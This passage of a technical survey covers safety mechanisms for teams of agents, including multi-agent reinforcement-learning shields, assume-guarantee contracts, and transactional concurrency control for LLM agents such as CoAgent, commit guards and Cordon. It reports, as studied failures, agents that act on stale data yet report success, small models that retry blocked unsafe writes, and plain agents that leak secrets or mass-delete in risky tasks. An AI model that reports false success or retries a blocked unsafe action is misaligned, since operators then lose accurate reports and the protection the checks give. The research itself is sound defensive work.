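*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes the need for communication by splitting a finished central shield into local ones. For each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action. It then tries to add individual actions one at a time, keeping each one only if every new combination is safe and each agent can still tell which state the shield will enter next.

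In the two-by-two example, suppose the algorithm starts with (0,0) and considers agent 1 first. It adds 1 for agent 1, because (1,0) is safe, and then rejects 1 for agent 2, because that would allow (1,1). This recovers the team's best action without an explicit promise. But if the algorithm considered agent 2 first, it would allow (0,1) instead. Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the "right of way". The choice of agent is arbitrary and doesn't depend on reward.

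Splitting the shield reduced flexibility only slightly in the grid tests. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per state, and the local shields allowed 22.07. Neither version had any violations, and the agents usually earned similar returns with both. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

In a second test, two particles with momentum observed their relative position but not their velocity. From random starts, unshielded agents averaged 115.7 violations over 100 episodes and a return of 33.2. With local shields, they had no violations and a return of 80.5. The shields could infer velocity from successive positions, while the policies reacted only to the current position.

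This method still requires a central shield, so it does not solve the problem of scale. It also assumes that all agents observe the same safety information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) set out to remove this assumption in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*.

### Contracts in a fixed order

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) use assume-guarantee contracts to avoid computing a central shield. They number the agents and let each one rely only on guarantees from lower-numbered agents, which prevents circular reasoning.

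Their first test was a line of ten cars, in which nine agents followed a lead car they did not control. Every gap had to stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A car cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and after a crash it stops and can no longer control the gap in front. A local shield therefore could not guarantee a safe gap until the designers let each car assume that the car behind would not hit it, which the shield of the car behind ensures.

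Computing a central shield for three cars with a maximum gap of 50 metres took 78 minutes, while computing the local shields took 3 seconds. For the full maximum gap of 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. The local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine agents could use it.

They then trained the agents one after another to keep the gaps small. The score added up all the gaps over 100 seconds, so lower was better. The trained shielded agents scored 26,435, or about 29 metres per gap on average, with no violations in testing. Shielded agents that moved at random scored 71,871. The best policy from MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning method without a shield, scored 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. Many other MAPPO runs scored above 100,000, mainly because of penalties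 for violations.

The second test was a chemical plant with ten agents, each controlling the flow into one tank. No tank could exceed its capacity, and the last two could not run empty. For one of those two, the shield could not prevent this alone, because the tank's outside supplier could not always meet demand. The designers therefore required every agent to guarantee that its tank would not run empty. Computing the shields took less than a second. The shielded agents had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy.

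The speed depends on finding suitable promises, which Brorholt and colleagues did by hand and call "an art". The fixed order also rules out agents that need promises from each other. Because agents are trained one at a time and each minimises its own cost, the team may also do worse than it could.

### Circular contracts certified together

Adalat and colleagues allow every agent to rely on every other agent's promise. To avoid a circular proof, they check all the promises at once. Each promise becomes an automaton, and a state x of the combined model records the environment and all the automata. Starting with W₀ as the set of all states, a computer calculates

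Wₖ₊₁ = {x : no promise is broken in x, and some R₁ × … × Rₙ leads only to states in Wₖ},

where each Rᵢ is a non-empty set of actions for agent i. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking. The contract is certified if the starting state is in the final set and the promises together imply the global safety rule. The shields then allow each agent the actions in its own Rᵢ. Every combination leads back into the final set, so all the promises continue to hold. Each agent must also be able to work out its Rᵢ from what it observes.

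One test shows why mutual promises help. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. Until the runner gets there, it must always have a way back. An ordinary local shield has to guard against the holders walking off, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. If the holders promise to stay on their plates, the shield can let the runner through.

The computer generates possible contracts from a limited set of formulas and keeps those that pass certification. During training, a selection program tries the certified contracts and favours those with high recent team returns. It switches contracts only between episodes, so each episode runs under a single contract.

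| Environment | Learning agents | Safety rule | Contracts checked | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 2 | Keep gaps within limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Grid routing | 2 | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Railway | 2 | No deadlocked trains | 4,097 | 337 |
| Food collection | 2 | No failed attempts to collect food | 4,097 | 390 |
| Doors and plates | 3 | Keep a way back for the runner | 2 | 1 |
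| Warehouse | 2 | Make way for robots carrying requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 |

The theorem rules out violations under all the certified contracts. Where ordinary local shields were available, contracts raised returns closer to those of a centrally controlled team with a shield. In the warehouse, routing and door environments, no ordinary local shields could enforce the chosen rule.

Training with contracts took between 0.73 and 1.04 hours per run with one learning method, about the same as with ordinary shields. These times exclude building the library of contracts, and Adalat and colleagues don't report how long that took. Their method can find promises that Brorholt and colleagues had to write by hand, but they tested it with at most three learning agents, whereas Brorholt and colleagues used ten. The method can recover the best safe policy only if the library contains a contract that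 permits that policy.

### Safe agents that stop moving

Blocking unsafe moves can leave agents stuck. Many robots that move continuously use a control barrier function, a quantity h that stays at or above zero while the robots are safe. Suppose two robots drive towards each other and must stay at least D metres apart. If g is the gap between them, then h = g − D. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

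where α is a positive constant. The robots may therefore close the gap at a speed of at most α(g − D). With D = 1 metre and α = 1 per second, the limit is 2 m/s when they are 3 metres apart, 0.5 m/s at 1.5 metres and zero at 1 metre. The robots slow almost to a standstill in front of each other. They never collide, but neither reaches its goal.

Two robots can get stuck even in open space. A filter that changes their velocities as little as possible removes only each robot's motion towards the other, so if they meet exactly head-on, no sideways motion is left and both stop. In practice, a small error might let them slide past each other, but in a narrow corridor one would have to reverse, which the filter never requires. PIBT handles such conflicts, where the map permits, by letting the higher-priority agent push the other out of the way.

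The same problem arises on grids. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested agents that saw only nearby cells and could not communicate. On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, the agents chose at random from the actions their shields allowed. A cautious shield often made agents stay where they were, while a second shield used the agents' observations to allow more moves.

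| Agents and viewing distance | Shield | Collision | No safe action available | All reached their goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 agents, 1 cell | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 agents, 1 cell | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 3 agents | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 agents, 1 cell | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 agents, 1 cell | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
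| 3 agents, 2 cells | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The agents reached their goals less often with the cautious shield than with no shield. A trained policy might do better than random choices, but no policy can make progress if the shield allows only "stay". When there were three agents and each could see only one cell away, the permissive shield often could not find any action that was guaranteed to be safe. Letting the agents see one cell further mostly solved this.

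A safety rule can prevent some blockages. In the railway environment of Adalat and colleagues, for example, the rule forbids deadlocks between trains. But ensuring that agents don't wait forever when they could move requires a liveness goal.

### Shields for liveness goals

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that enforce liveness as well as safety. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to a charging station while it earns rewards elsewhere.

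STARs use a strategy template, which turns the long-term goal into instructions about individual moves. The template forbids some moves and identifies others that the agent must eventually stop making. It also identifies groups of moves from which the agent must keep choosing if it keeps returning to the same places. The policy still decides most of the agent's route.

At each step, the shield shifts the policy's action probabilities towards moves that make progress. An adjustable parameter controls how strongly it does so. Suppose the robot repeatedly passes a turning to the charging station, and the shield ensures that it takes the turning with probability p each time. The probability that it has not taken the turning after n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. On average, the robot needs 50 passes to take the turning if p = 0.02 and two if p = 0.5. A lower setting interferes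 less with the policy but slows progress. An operator can raise the setting when the battery is low.

Anand and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the specified goals. They also prove that a weak enough setting keeps the expected reward as close as desired to the unshielded optimum, provided the robot can travel between any two states in the winning region. The shield can adapt while running if someone adds an obstacle or goal, or if some of the robot's actions stop working.

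The experiments with STARs used a single simulated robot. With several agents, one agent's progress may depend on the others. If another robot is free to block the only corridor forever, no shield on the first robot can guarantee that the first robot gets through. The other robot would need a liveness contract of its own, such as a promise that it will always eventually clear the corridor.

### A finite and faithful model

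All the guarantees above depend on a finite model of how actions change the world. The model can leave out details that do not affect safety, but it must include every transition that could lead to a violation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) points out that a shield can give its guarantee without exact probabilities if the model contains the right set of possible transitions.

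A shield can approve a collision if its model doesn't allow for walls. In the row of six cells, suppose blue is in the leftmost cell, orange is next to it, and both move left. The wall stops blue, and orange moves into blue's cell. A model that tracks only distance would predict that they stay one cell apart, so the shield would approve the moves.

Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their environment models that contained "subtle but serious bugs" before they got them right. Pranger and Könighofer's software can generate models automatically for its own grid worlds, but they call faithful modelling in general "a formidable challenge". Their software also lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces.

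Limited observation makes the model larger because an agent that cannot tell which state it is in must track the set of states it might be in. With 20 states, there are 2²⁰ − 1 possible sets, a little over a million. Carr and colleagues divide a single agent's environment into smaller areas and compute a shield for each. They report that this works in environments 100 times as large as earlier model-based methods could handle.

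Another approach is to learn the shield. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis do this without a model or safety specification, for cooperating agents that can observe the whole environment. But a learned shield gives a weaker guarantee. In *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, Melcer aims to prevent violations completely when a model is available, but only to maximise safety when it is not.

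## Transactions and repair after a conflict

Locks, supervisors and shields stop a harmful action before it happens, so some agent has to wait or choose another action. Databases often let programs proceed instead, then check the results for conflicts and redo the conflicting work. This suits learned agents because nobody has to predict which resources an agent will use. But redoing an agent's work can take minutes of inference, and some of its actions may be impossible to undo.

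### Stale reads, lost updates and serializability

A stale read occurs when an agent acts on a value that another agent has changed since the first agent read it. In a lost update, a later save erases an earlier one, as when B overwrites A's fix to version 7. A stale read can do damage even if nobody overwrites anything, as in the renamed function example.

A run is serializable if it has the same result as running the agents one after another in at least one order. Language models may do the same task differently each time, so "the same result" needs a careful definition. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies its requirements to the effects an agent commits (makes final), not to the steps that led to them. With two agents, a tester can write down what must be true after either serial order and check that it holds after the run. Serializability does not show whether the work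 is good, because agents can also produce a bad fix when they run one after another.

A precedence graph tests for serializability. It has a point for each agent. Two actions conflict if they concern the same object and at least one of them is a write. If an action by A comes before a conflicting action by B, the graph has an arrow A → B. Take the lost update:

1. A reads the file.
2. B reads the file.
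3. A writes the file.
4. B writes the file.

A reads before B writes, which gives A → B, and B reads before A writes, which gives B → A. The arrows form a loop, so neither agent can count as having gone first.

If the graph has no loop, the run is serializable. The agents can be listed so that every arrow points forward, and swapping neighbouring actions that do not conflict then brings each agent's actions together without changing the result. A run whose graph has a loop may still match a serial order, for example if a third agent later overwrites the disputed value.

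### Two-phase locking and optimistic control

Two-phase locking prevents loops by making agents wait. In its usual form, each agent follows three steps:

1. Before reading an object, it takes a shared lock, which several agents can hold at once.
2. Before writing an object, it takes an exclusive lock, which it can get only if no other agent holds a lock on that object.
3. It keeps every lock until it has finished, then releases them all.

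Under two-phase locking, an agent collects all its locks before it releases any. If the graph contains A → B, B took the lock for its conflicting action after A released its own, so A finished collecting locks before B did. The graph therefore cannot contain a loop, because some agent would have to finish collecting before itself. An agent that releases its read lock while it thinks and then takes a write lock violates the two-phase rule, and can cause a lost update even though it locks every access.

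Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks:

1. The agent reads freely, and the system records which version of each object it read.
2. The agent's writes go into a private buffer.
3. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anyone has changed an object it read.
4. If nobody has, the system applies all the buffered writes. Otherwise, it discards them and the agent starts again.

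The system must check an agent's reads and apply its writes in one indivisible step. If the check succeeds, everything the agent read is still current when its writes are applied, so the result is the same as if the agent had done all its work at that moment. The order in which agents commit is therefore a valid serial order. Checking only the file being written, as Cursor's optimistic trial did, would miss the renamed function because that change is in another file.

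The number of attempts a transaction needs depends on how long it lasts. Suppose other agents make changes at random times, once every ten minutes on average, to data that A has read. A database transaction that lasts 10 milliseconds fails the check about once in 60,000 attempts. An agent that works for ten minutes passes 37% of the time (e⁻¹) and needs 2.7 attempts on average. If it reads more data, so that conflicting changes come every five minutes on average, it needs 7.4 attempts.

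Both methods also need some control over the shared objects. Optimistic concurrency control needs a buffer for uncommitted writes, and two-phase locking needs a way to undo the writes of a transaction it aborts to break a deadlock. Lyu and colleagues point out that a live cluster, where commands take effect at once, provides neither by default.

### Are failures of agent teams concurrency faults?

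Yang and colleagues argue that many failures of agent teams are concurrency faults, which are likely because agents spend a long time on inference between reading shared state and writing to it. Suppose one agent announces a plan, another sends a correction, and a third starts work before the correction reaches it. The third agent has acted on a stale read, even though every message was clear. Yang and colleagues argue that better models will not remove the problem, because the chance of a conflict approaches certainty as the number of agents grows. They limit the claim to agents that share changeable state.

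The definition of serializability suggests testing such claims by running the same agents one after another. If a failure disappears, timing caused it, but concurrency control cannot prevent a failure that occurs in every order. Most of the evidence Yang and colleagues cite lacks this comparison.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) reports scores of 63.3% for teams of agents with separate workspaces and 55.5% for teams sharing one. These are a language model's grades of code for reproducing research papers, not success rates, and all the teams used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents in the shared workspace were told to stay out of each other's files, but nothing enforced this. On a second benchmark, writing Python libraries, the gap was smaller (59.1% against 56.1%), and even the teams sharing a workspace beat a single agent, which scored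 53.1%.

Differences in planning can matter more than the 7.8-point gap. In two runs of the isolated system on one library, the agents passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. In the weaker run, the managing agent never assigned an agent to a file that much of the library depended on. Separate workspaces probably help, but the gap is a poor measure of how much damage stale reads and lost updates do. On the research papers, the isolated team also took longer than a single agent (2,080 seconds against 1,804) and cost about twice as much.

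Giving agents separate workspaces does not make a run serializable. If one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name in a different file, Git can merge both changes without reporting a conflict, and only a test of the merged program would reveal the broken call.

Yang and colleagues also attribute 67.1% of failures in the Silo-Bench benchmark to concurrency. This figure is the sum of two rates in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026): 37.2% for agents that answered too early and 29.9% for teams that could not agree on an answer. But these are shares of all 301 runs, including successful ones, and 67 runs had both problems. Counting each run once gives 135 runs, or 45% of the total. If all 135 failed, they make up 91% of the 148 failures, so the correct share may be higher than 67.1%.

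The more serious problem is that these may not have been concurrency faults at all. Each agent in Silo-Bench held a fixed piece of data that no other agent could change, and the agents acted in rounds. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. A barrier, which makes agents wait until all the others have reported, might have helped, but a lock or a transaction would not. The two papers share three authors, yet Liu and colleagues blame how the agents reason when combining information.

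Another 36.9% comes from MAST, a classification of failures in agent teams that includes a category called "inter-agent misalignment". According to *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), this category covers six kinds of failure, such as not asking for clarification, withholding information and acting against one's own stated reasoning. None of the six is defined as a stale read, and an agent can contradict its own reasoning with no other agent present.

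Some failures described as misunderstandings may involve timing. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents succeeded only 25% of the time, around 50% below the rate for one agent that built both features. *CooperBench* attributes this gap to poor mutual understanding. But the single agent could see its finished first feature while it built the second, whereas two agents working at once had no finished feature to look at. Running the two agents one after the other would help separate the two explanations.

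Yang and colleagues explain convincingly how concurrency faults arise, but their figures do not show how many failures these faults cause. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, compared the same pairs of agents running together and one after another.

### Two correct agents and a wrong result

One of their cases is the pair of agents that deadlocked under locks on a Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had left three services, including one called `geo`, running a bad image (a packaged version of the software). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for `geo`, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of live traffic, using whatever image `geo` was running. Without coordination, this happened:

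| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three with the bad image |
| 4.5 s | B reads `geo`'s image, which is still bad |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with the same image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. Neither serial order gives this result. If A ran first, B would copy the repaired image, and if B ran first, A would find the canary and repair it too. The precedence graph has a cycle because A's list operation came before B created the canary (A → B), and B's read came before A's repair (B → A).

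A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside its task. No alarm sounded, because the canary would receive no traffic until the next release. A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, so telling the agents to write to different objects would not have helped.

### How CoAgent repairs a conflict

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, a layer between agents and their tools that aims for a serializable result without making agents wait or start again. It works as follows:

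1. **Order.** The system ranks the agents at launch. The final result should match a run in that order.
2. **Reads.** An agent's read includes writes by higher-ranked agents but leaves out writes by lower-ranked ones, even if those have already happened. For files, the system can keep old copies. For state it cannot copy, it may have to undo later writes temporarily.
3. **Writes.** A write takes effect immediately. If it arrives after a lower-ranked agent's write to the same object, the system undoes the lower-ranked write, applies the late one and then restores the order. If the lower-ranked agent's write would replace the value anyway, the system only records the late one.
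4. **Notifications.** If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, the system tells the lower-ranked agent before its next step. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.
5. **Finish.** An agent cannot commit while it has unread notifications.

Notifications travel only down the ranking, which prevents livelock.

The system can undo a write only if it has already saved the information needed to reverse it. Once an agent has deleted a database, it is too late to save that information. Each tool that makes reversible changes therefore has one part that saves what an undo would need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it.

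In the canary case, A ranked above B. When A repaired `geo`, the system notified B, which reread the image and changed only that setting on the canary. B finished 6.4 seconds after A's write. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 for serial execution and 63.7 for optimistic control. Under optimistic control, B had to start again because it had begun by reading the whole cluster, so A's repairs invalidated its work.

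### Speed, tokens and correctness

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks, five in a simulated office and five on a live cluster. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. The averages were:

| Method | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Deadlocks or aborts per trial | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 1× | 1× | None | Reference |
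| No coordination | About 1.5× | About 1× | None | 13% of trials passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks | Far above no coordination |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts | Far above no coordination |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | No deadlocks | About 5% below serial |

The 13% figure is strong evidence that timing alone can ruin the work of agents that succeed when run separately. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Lyu and colleagues chose each second task to conflict with the first. They also tested only two agents at a time.

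The deadlocks under two-phase locking arose when agents asked to upgrade read locks to write locks. Taking write locks at the start would prevent many of these deadlocks, but one agent would then wait for most of the other's run. Two-phase locking would probably still be little faster than serial execution.

### When the agent misjudges a change

CoAgent's proof of serializability relies on three assumptions. Each agent must be able to complete its task alone. Every action on shared state must go through a tool that correctly declares what it reads and writes. An agent notified of a change must correctly judge which parts of its work the change affects.

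The last assumption failed in 5 of 100 trials. In each failure, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The true failure rate could plausibly be about 2% to 11%. If a team meets 20 such conflicts in a day, each with an independent 5% risk of a wrong result, the chance of at least one wrong result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Such an error is also hard to notice, because an agent that wrongly dismisses a change carries on and reports success, as both agents did in the original canary case. The system can confirm that it delivered the notification, but it cannot check the agent's decision without understanding the task. Two-phase locking and optimistic control do not rely on the agent's judgment, but they are slow because they delay the agent or discard its work even when the change is harmless.

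CoAgent itself orders writes correctly, so an agent's misjudgment cannot cause a lost update between two correctly declared writes. The agent may still write something based on a stale read. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such mistakes, which would lower the failure rate but not guarantee correctness. For objects where an error would do serious harm, an operator could make the agent start again whenever something it read has changed.

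A general command line cannot declare in advance what a command will touch, so CoAgent gives agents specific tools that do. A second language model, the ToolSmith, builds these on request and may read the system but not change it. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks. Agents using them completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary command line. The test did not involve conflicts between agents, and Lyu and colleagues think the tools helped mainly by suggesting what to check. The declarations can also be wrong. If the ToolSmith leaves out something a tool changes, CoAgent does not notify agents that have read it.

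### Guards that let harmless changes through

A program can sometimes determine whether a change matters, so the agent does not have to. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied commit guards, which check an action at the moment it takes effect. The study used sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as promoting a snapshot of data or deleting a file. Between the agent's read and its write, another program made either a harmful change or a harmless one. For example, promoting a snapshot is unsafe if the snapshot fails validation, but still safe if someone only updates its audit record, even though that update raises its version number.

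| Guard | Blocks the write if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | The database's overall change counter has moved | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | The row the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition | The action's safety conditions no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

All three guards stopped every unsafe write that the declared conditions covered. Without a guard, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. A separate check just before the write did no better than having no guard when the change came between the check and the write. The version guard blocks every harmless change to the row and none elsewhere, so the 80% figure depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose and is not an estimate for real systems.

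The condition guard catches only the dangers covered by its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five that the list left out, and it missed all five. The other two guards caught the three that changed the row but missed the two that changed another table. In one of the two missed cases, a new job began to depend on a file just before the agent deleted it. Adding a check for new dependencies to the condition guard was not enough, because the deletion could go through while the other program was still saving its reference to the file. The check worked only when both programs first took the same lock.

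A condition guard would not have fixed the canary case either. B's condition was that the canary and `geo` have the same image, which was true when B created the canary because both images were bad. A's repair made the condition false two seconds later. A guard protects only one action at the moment it runs, whereas serializability covers everything the agents read and write.

The system must also supply the version number itself. When the guard used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of writes were unsafe. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had received, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. When the system used the number it had recorded at the time of the read, no writes were unsafe.

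What the system tells a blocked agent matters as well. After a harmful change, Zheng and colleagues counted how often four small models tried the unsafe action again:

| Message after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the state | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
| A safety condition failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
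| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

CoAgent's notifications include the changed object and its new value, but not which of the agent's assumptions has failed. If an operator has already written those assumptions down as conditions, adding the failed condition to the notification might reduce misjudgments. Nobody has tested this with CoAgent.

### Effects that cannot be undone

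Undoing and repairing work only while the effects remain reversible. Compensation, a later action that makes up for an earlier one, covers a few more cases. A refund compensates for a payment, and cancelling a hotel booking compensates for making it, though the hotel may keep a fee. Cancelling may not be enough if another agent has already acted on the booking, and nothing compensates for sending a confidential email to the wrong person.

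The safest way to handle such effects is to hold them until the rest of the task is final. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with an outbox. The system makes file changes in a private copy and puts messages and other outside actions in the outbox. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either publishes the files and releases the outbox or discards both. While publishing, it locks resources in a fixed order to prevent deadlock.

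Plain agents caused the harmful effect in all 45 risky tasks that Chen and colleagues designed. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. These tasks involved dangers such as leaked secrets and mass deletions by a single agent, so the results do not show how well Cordon handles conflicts between agents. Approving every risky task raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. Rejecting them all reduced the average to 23.6 seconds because the agents stopped earlier.

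*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with an order between agents. Reversible actions run immediately, and the system compensates for them if the task fails. Emails and payments wait until the task is complete and no earlier conflicting work on the same resources can still arrive. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, Atomix released only the valid ones. This relies on correct labels, because an email that a developer labels as reversible goes out immediately.

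CoAgent is stricter than Atomix because it refuses an irreversible action until every higher-ranked agent has committed, even those doing unrelated work. Atomix causes less delay because it waits only for work on the same resources. In either system, an earlier agent that never finishes can block the action forever, so the operator should set a time limit after which the system aborts that agent and undoes its work.

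An operator can label each tool's reversibility before the agents start and treat any unlabelled tool as irreversible. Just before releasing an irreversible action, the system should check the action's conditions again, because they may have changed while it waited. The system should also attach an idempotency key, a unique identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. Without one, if the system crashes just after a payment, it cannot tell whether retrying would pay twice. In that situation, Cordon does not resend the request unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

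Holding an effect does not work if the agent needs a reply to it before continuing. A task that emails a customer for permission and then deploys a change has to become two transactions. The first ends by sending the email. The second begins when the customer answers, and it rereads the repository because other agents may have changed it.

One irreversible effect can also succeed while another fails. If a payment goes through and the confirmation email then fails, the system cannot undo the payment. Mohammadi and colleagues note that no layer above the tools can ensure that effects on separate outside services either all happen or all fail. The designer can only choose the less harmful order and have the system report the unfinished part to a person. Here the payment should go first, because a missing confirmation is easier to fix than a confirmation sent for a payment that failed.

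## How the cost grows with agents, resources and rules

A single lock over a whole repository needs no preparation, but it makes twenty agents work one at a time. A maximally permissive supervisor lets them do as much at once as safety allows, but with twenty agents it may be impossible to compute. Such mechanisms can be compared by how much computation they need beforehand, how much checking they need at run time, and how much parallel work they forbid. Reducing one of these often means accepting more of another.

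### State explosion

If each agent has ten states, two agents have 10 × 10 = 100 joint states, and n agents have 10ⁿ. The table shows how long a computer would take to visit them all at a million states per second.

| Agents | Joint states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

This growth is called state explosion. Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only three more agents in the same time.

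Rules can multiply the states too. To enforce "no deployment unless the tests have run since the last change", a supervisor must keep track of whether they have run, which can double the number of states. Ten such rules can multiply it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

A system with a huge number of joint states can sometimes still be checked. D-Finder, for example, handled about 10⁹⁰ states without listing them. The complexity results below concern whether any method can find such a shortcut in every case.

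### Deadlock avoidance when needs are known

The banker's algorithm has such a shortcut. With n agents and m types of resource, it needs at most n passes over the agents, so it makes at most m × n² comparisons. For 100 agents and 10 types of resource, that is at most 100,000 comparisons, which a computer can make in a fraction of a second.

The algorithm is fast because it ignores the order in which agents use resources. Suppose agent A uses the repository R, releases it and then uses the deployment slot D, while agent B uses D, releases it and then uses R. They can never deadlock, but because each has declared a maximum of one R and one D, the algorithm refuses to give D to B while A holds R.

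A controller with each agent's exact sequence of requests could avoid such refusals, but the calculation may be much harder. Lawley and Reveliotis, in *Deadlock Avoidance for Sequential Resource Allocation Systems*, review when a computer can quickly decide whether a state is safe, meaning that some order of grants lets every process finish:

- **Known sequences.** Suppose processes request and release one type of resource at a time. The problem is easy if their periods of use are nested, so that any two periods are either separate or one contains the other. A and B meet this condition. Without nesting, the problem is NP-complete.
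- **Resources that run out.** The banker's algorithm gives exact answers if each process that finishes either adds to the supply of every resource or reduces the supply of every resource. If some processes do both, the problem is NP-complete. An agent that returns GPU slots but uses up tokens does both.
- **One resource at a time.** Lawley and Reveliotis studied processes that follow fixed routes, like parts moving between machines in a factory. Each releases its current resource only when it receives the next. They proved that this case is also NP-complete.

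In the factory case, detecting an existing deadlock is easy, but it is hard to recognise a state in which a future deadlock has become inevitable. If a system has no such states, the controller only has to check that the next grant does not itself cause a deadlock.

In practice, a controller that must answer quickly uses a simpler rule that refuses some safe requests. Learned agents usually cannot supply exact sequences anyway.

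### Supervisors for many agents

Computing a supervisor is limited to N² × T steps, as noted earlier, but N, the number of reachable states, can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, Gohari and Wonham (2000) studied systems of m components running at once under n rules that must all hold. They showed that the problem is NP-hard if either m or n can grow. They concluded that, in general, solving it requires building a state space whose size is exponential in m + n.

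Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, showed that deciding whether a suitable supervisor exists is PSPACE-complete even in a simple case, where each component is a finite automaton, the supervisor observes every event, and a single further automaton describes exactly which runs to allow. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class and at least as hard as NP-complete ones. The memory needed to decide whether a supervisor exists therefore grows only polynomially, but the time probably grows faster than any polynomial.

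Rohloff and Lafortune proved that judging each action only when an agent proposes it can be as hard as doing the calculation in advance. Even deciding whether one action is safe in the starting state is PSPACE-complete, because the action may set off a long chain of uncontrollable events, any of which could break a rule. A harness can check an action quickly only if someone has already done the calculation or the rules have a simple form.

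These results describe the worst case as the number of components grows. If the number of components is fixed, the computing time is polynomial in the size of each one, so a supervisor for three agents with ten states each is easy to compute. Checking a supervisor can also be easier than designing one. If a supervisor and a single model of the whole system already exist, a computer can check any number of rules one at a time, and the total time is the sum of the times for each check.

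### Supervisors with partial information

Like a shield, a supervisor that misses some events must track every state the system might be in. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that supervisory control is tractable when a single supervisor observes every event, but intractable in general when it misses some. *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) extended this work to several supervisors.

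With several supervisors, there are some questions that no general method can answer. Suppose A's log contains only A's actions and B's only B's. In one run, A reads a file and then B changes it. In another, B changes the file before A reads it. Both runs leave "read" in A's log and "change" in B's, so even someone who compares the complete logs cannot tell whether A's copy is out of date.

To state this generally, let L be the set of possible runs and K the set of good ones. Let Pᵢ(s) be the part of run s that observer i records. The observers can jointly tell good runs from bad ones if there is no good run s and bad run s′ such that

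Pᵢ(s) = Pᵢ(s′) for every observer i.

Tripakis (2001) proved in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* that this question is decidable for one observer but undecidable for two or more, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system, however much time it has. One difficulty is that one log can run arbitrarily far ahead of the other, so a program with fixed memory cannot always match them up. Tripakis also showed that a related problem of decentralised control is undecidable. In 1990, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner reached a similar result for deriving separate programs from one specification when each program has access to different information.

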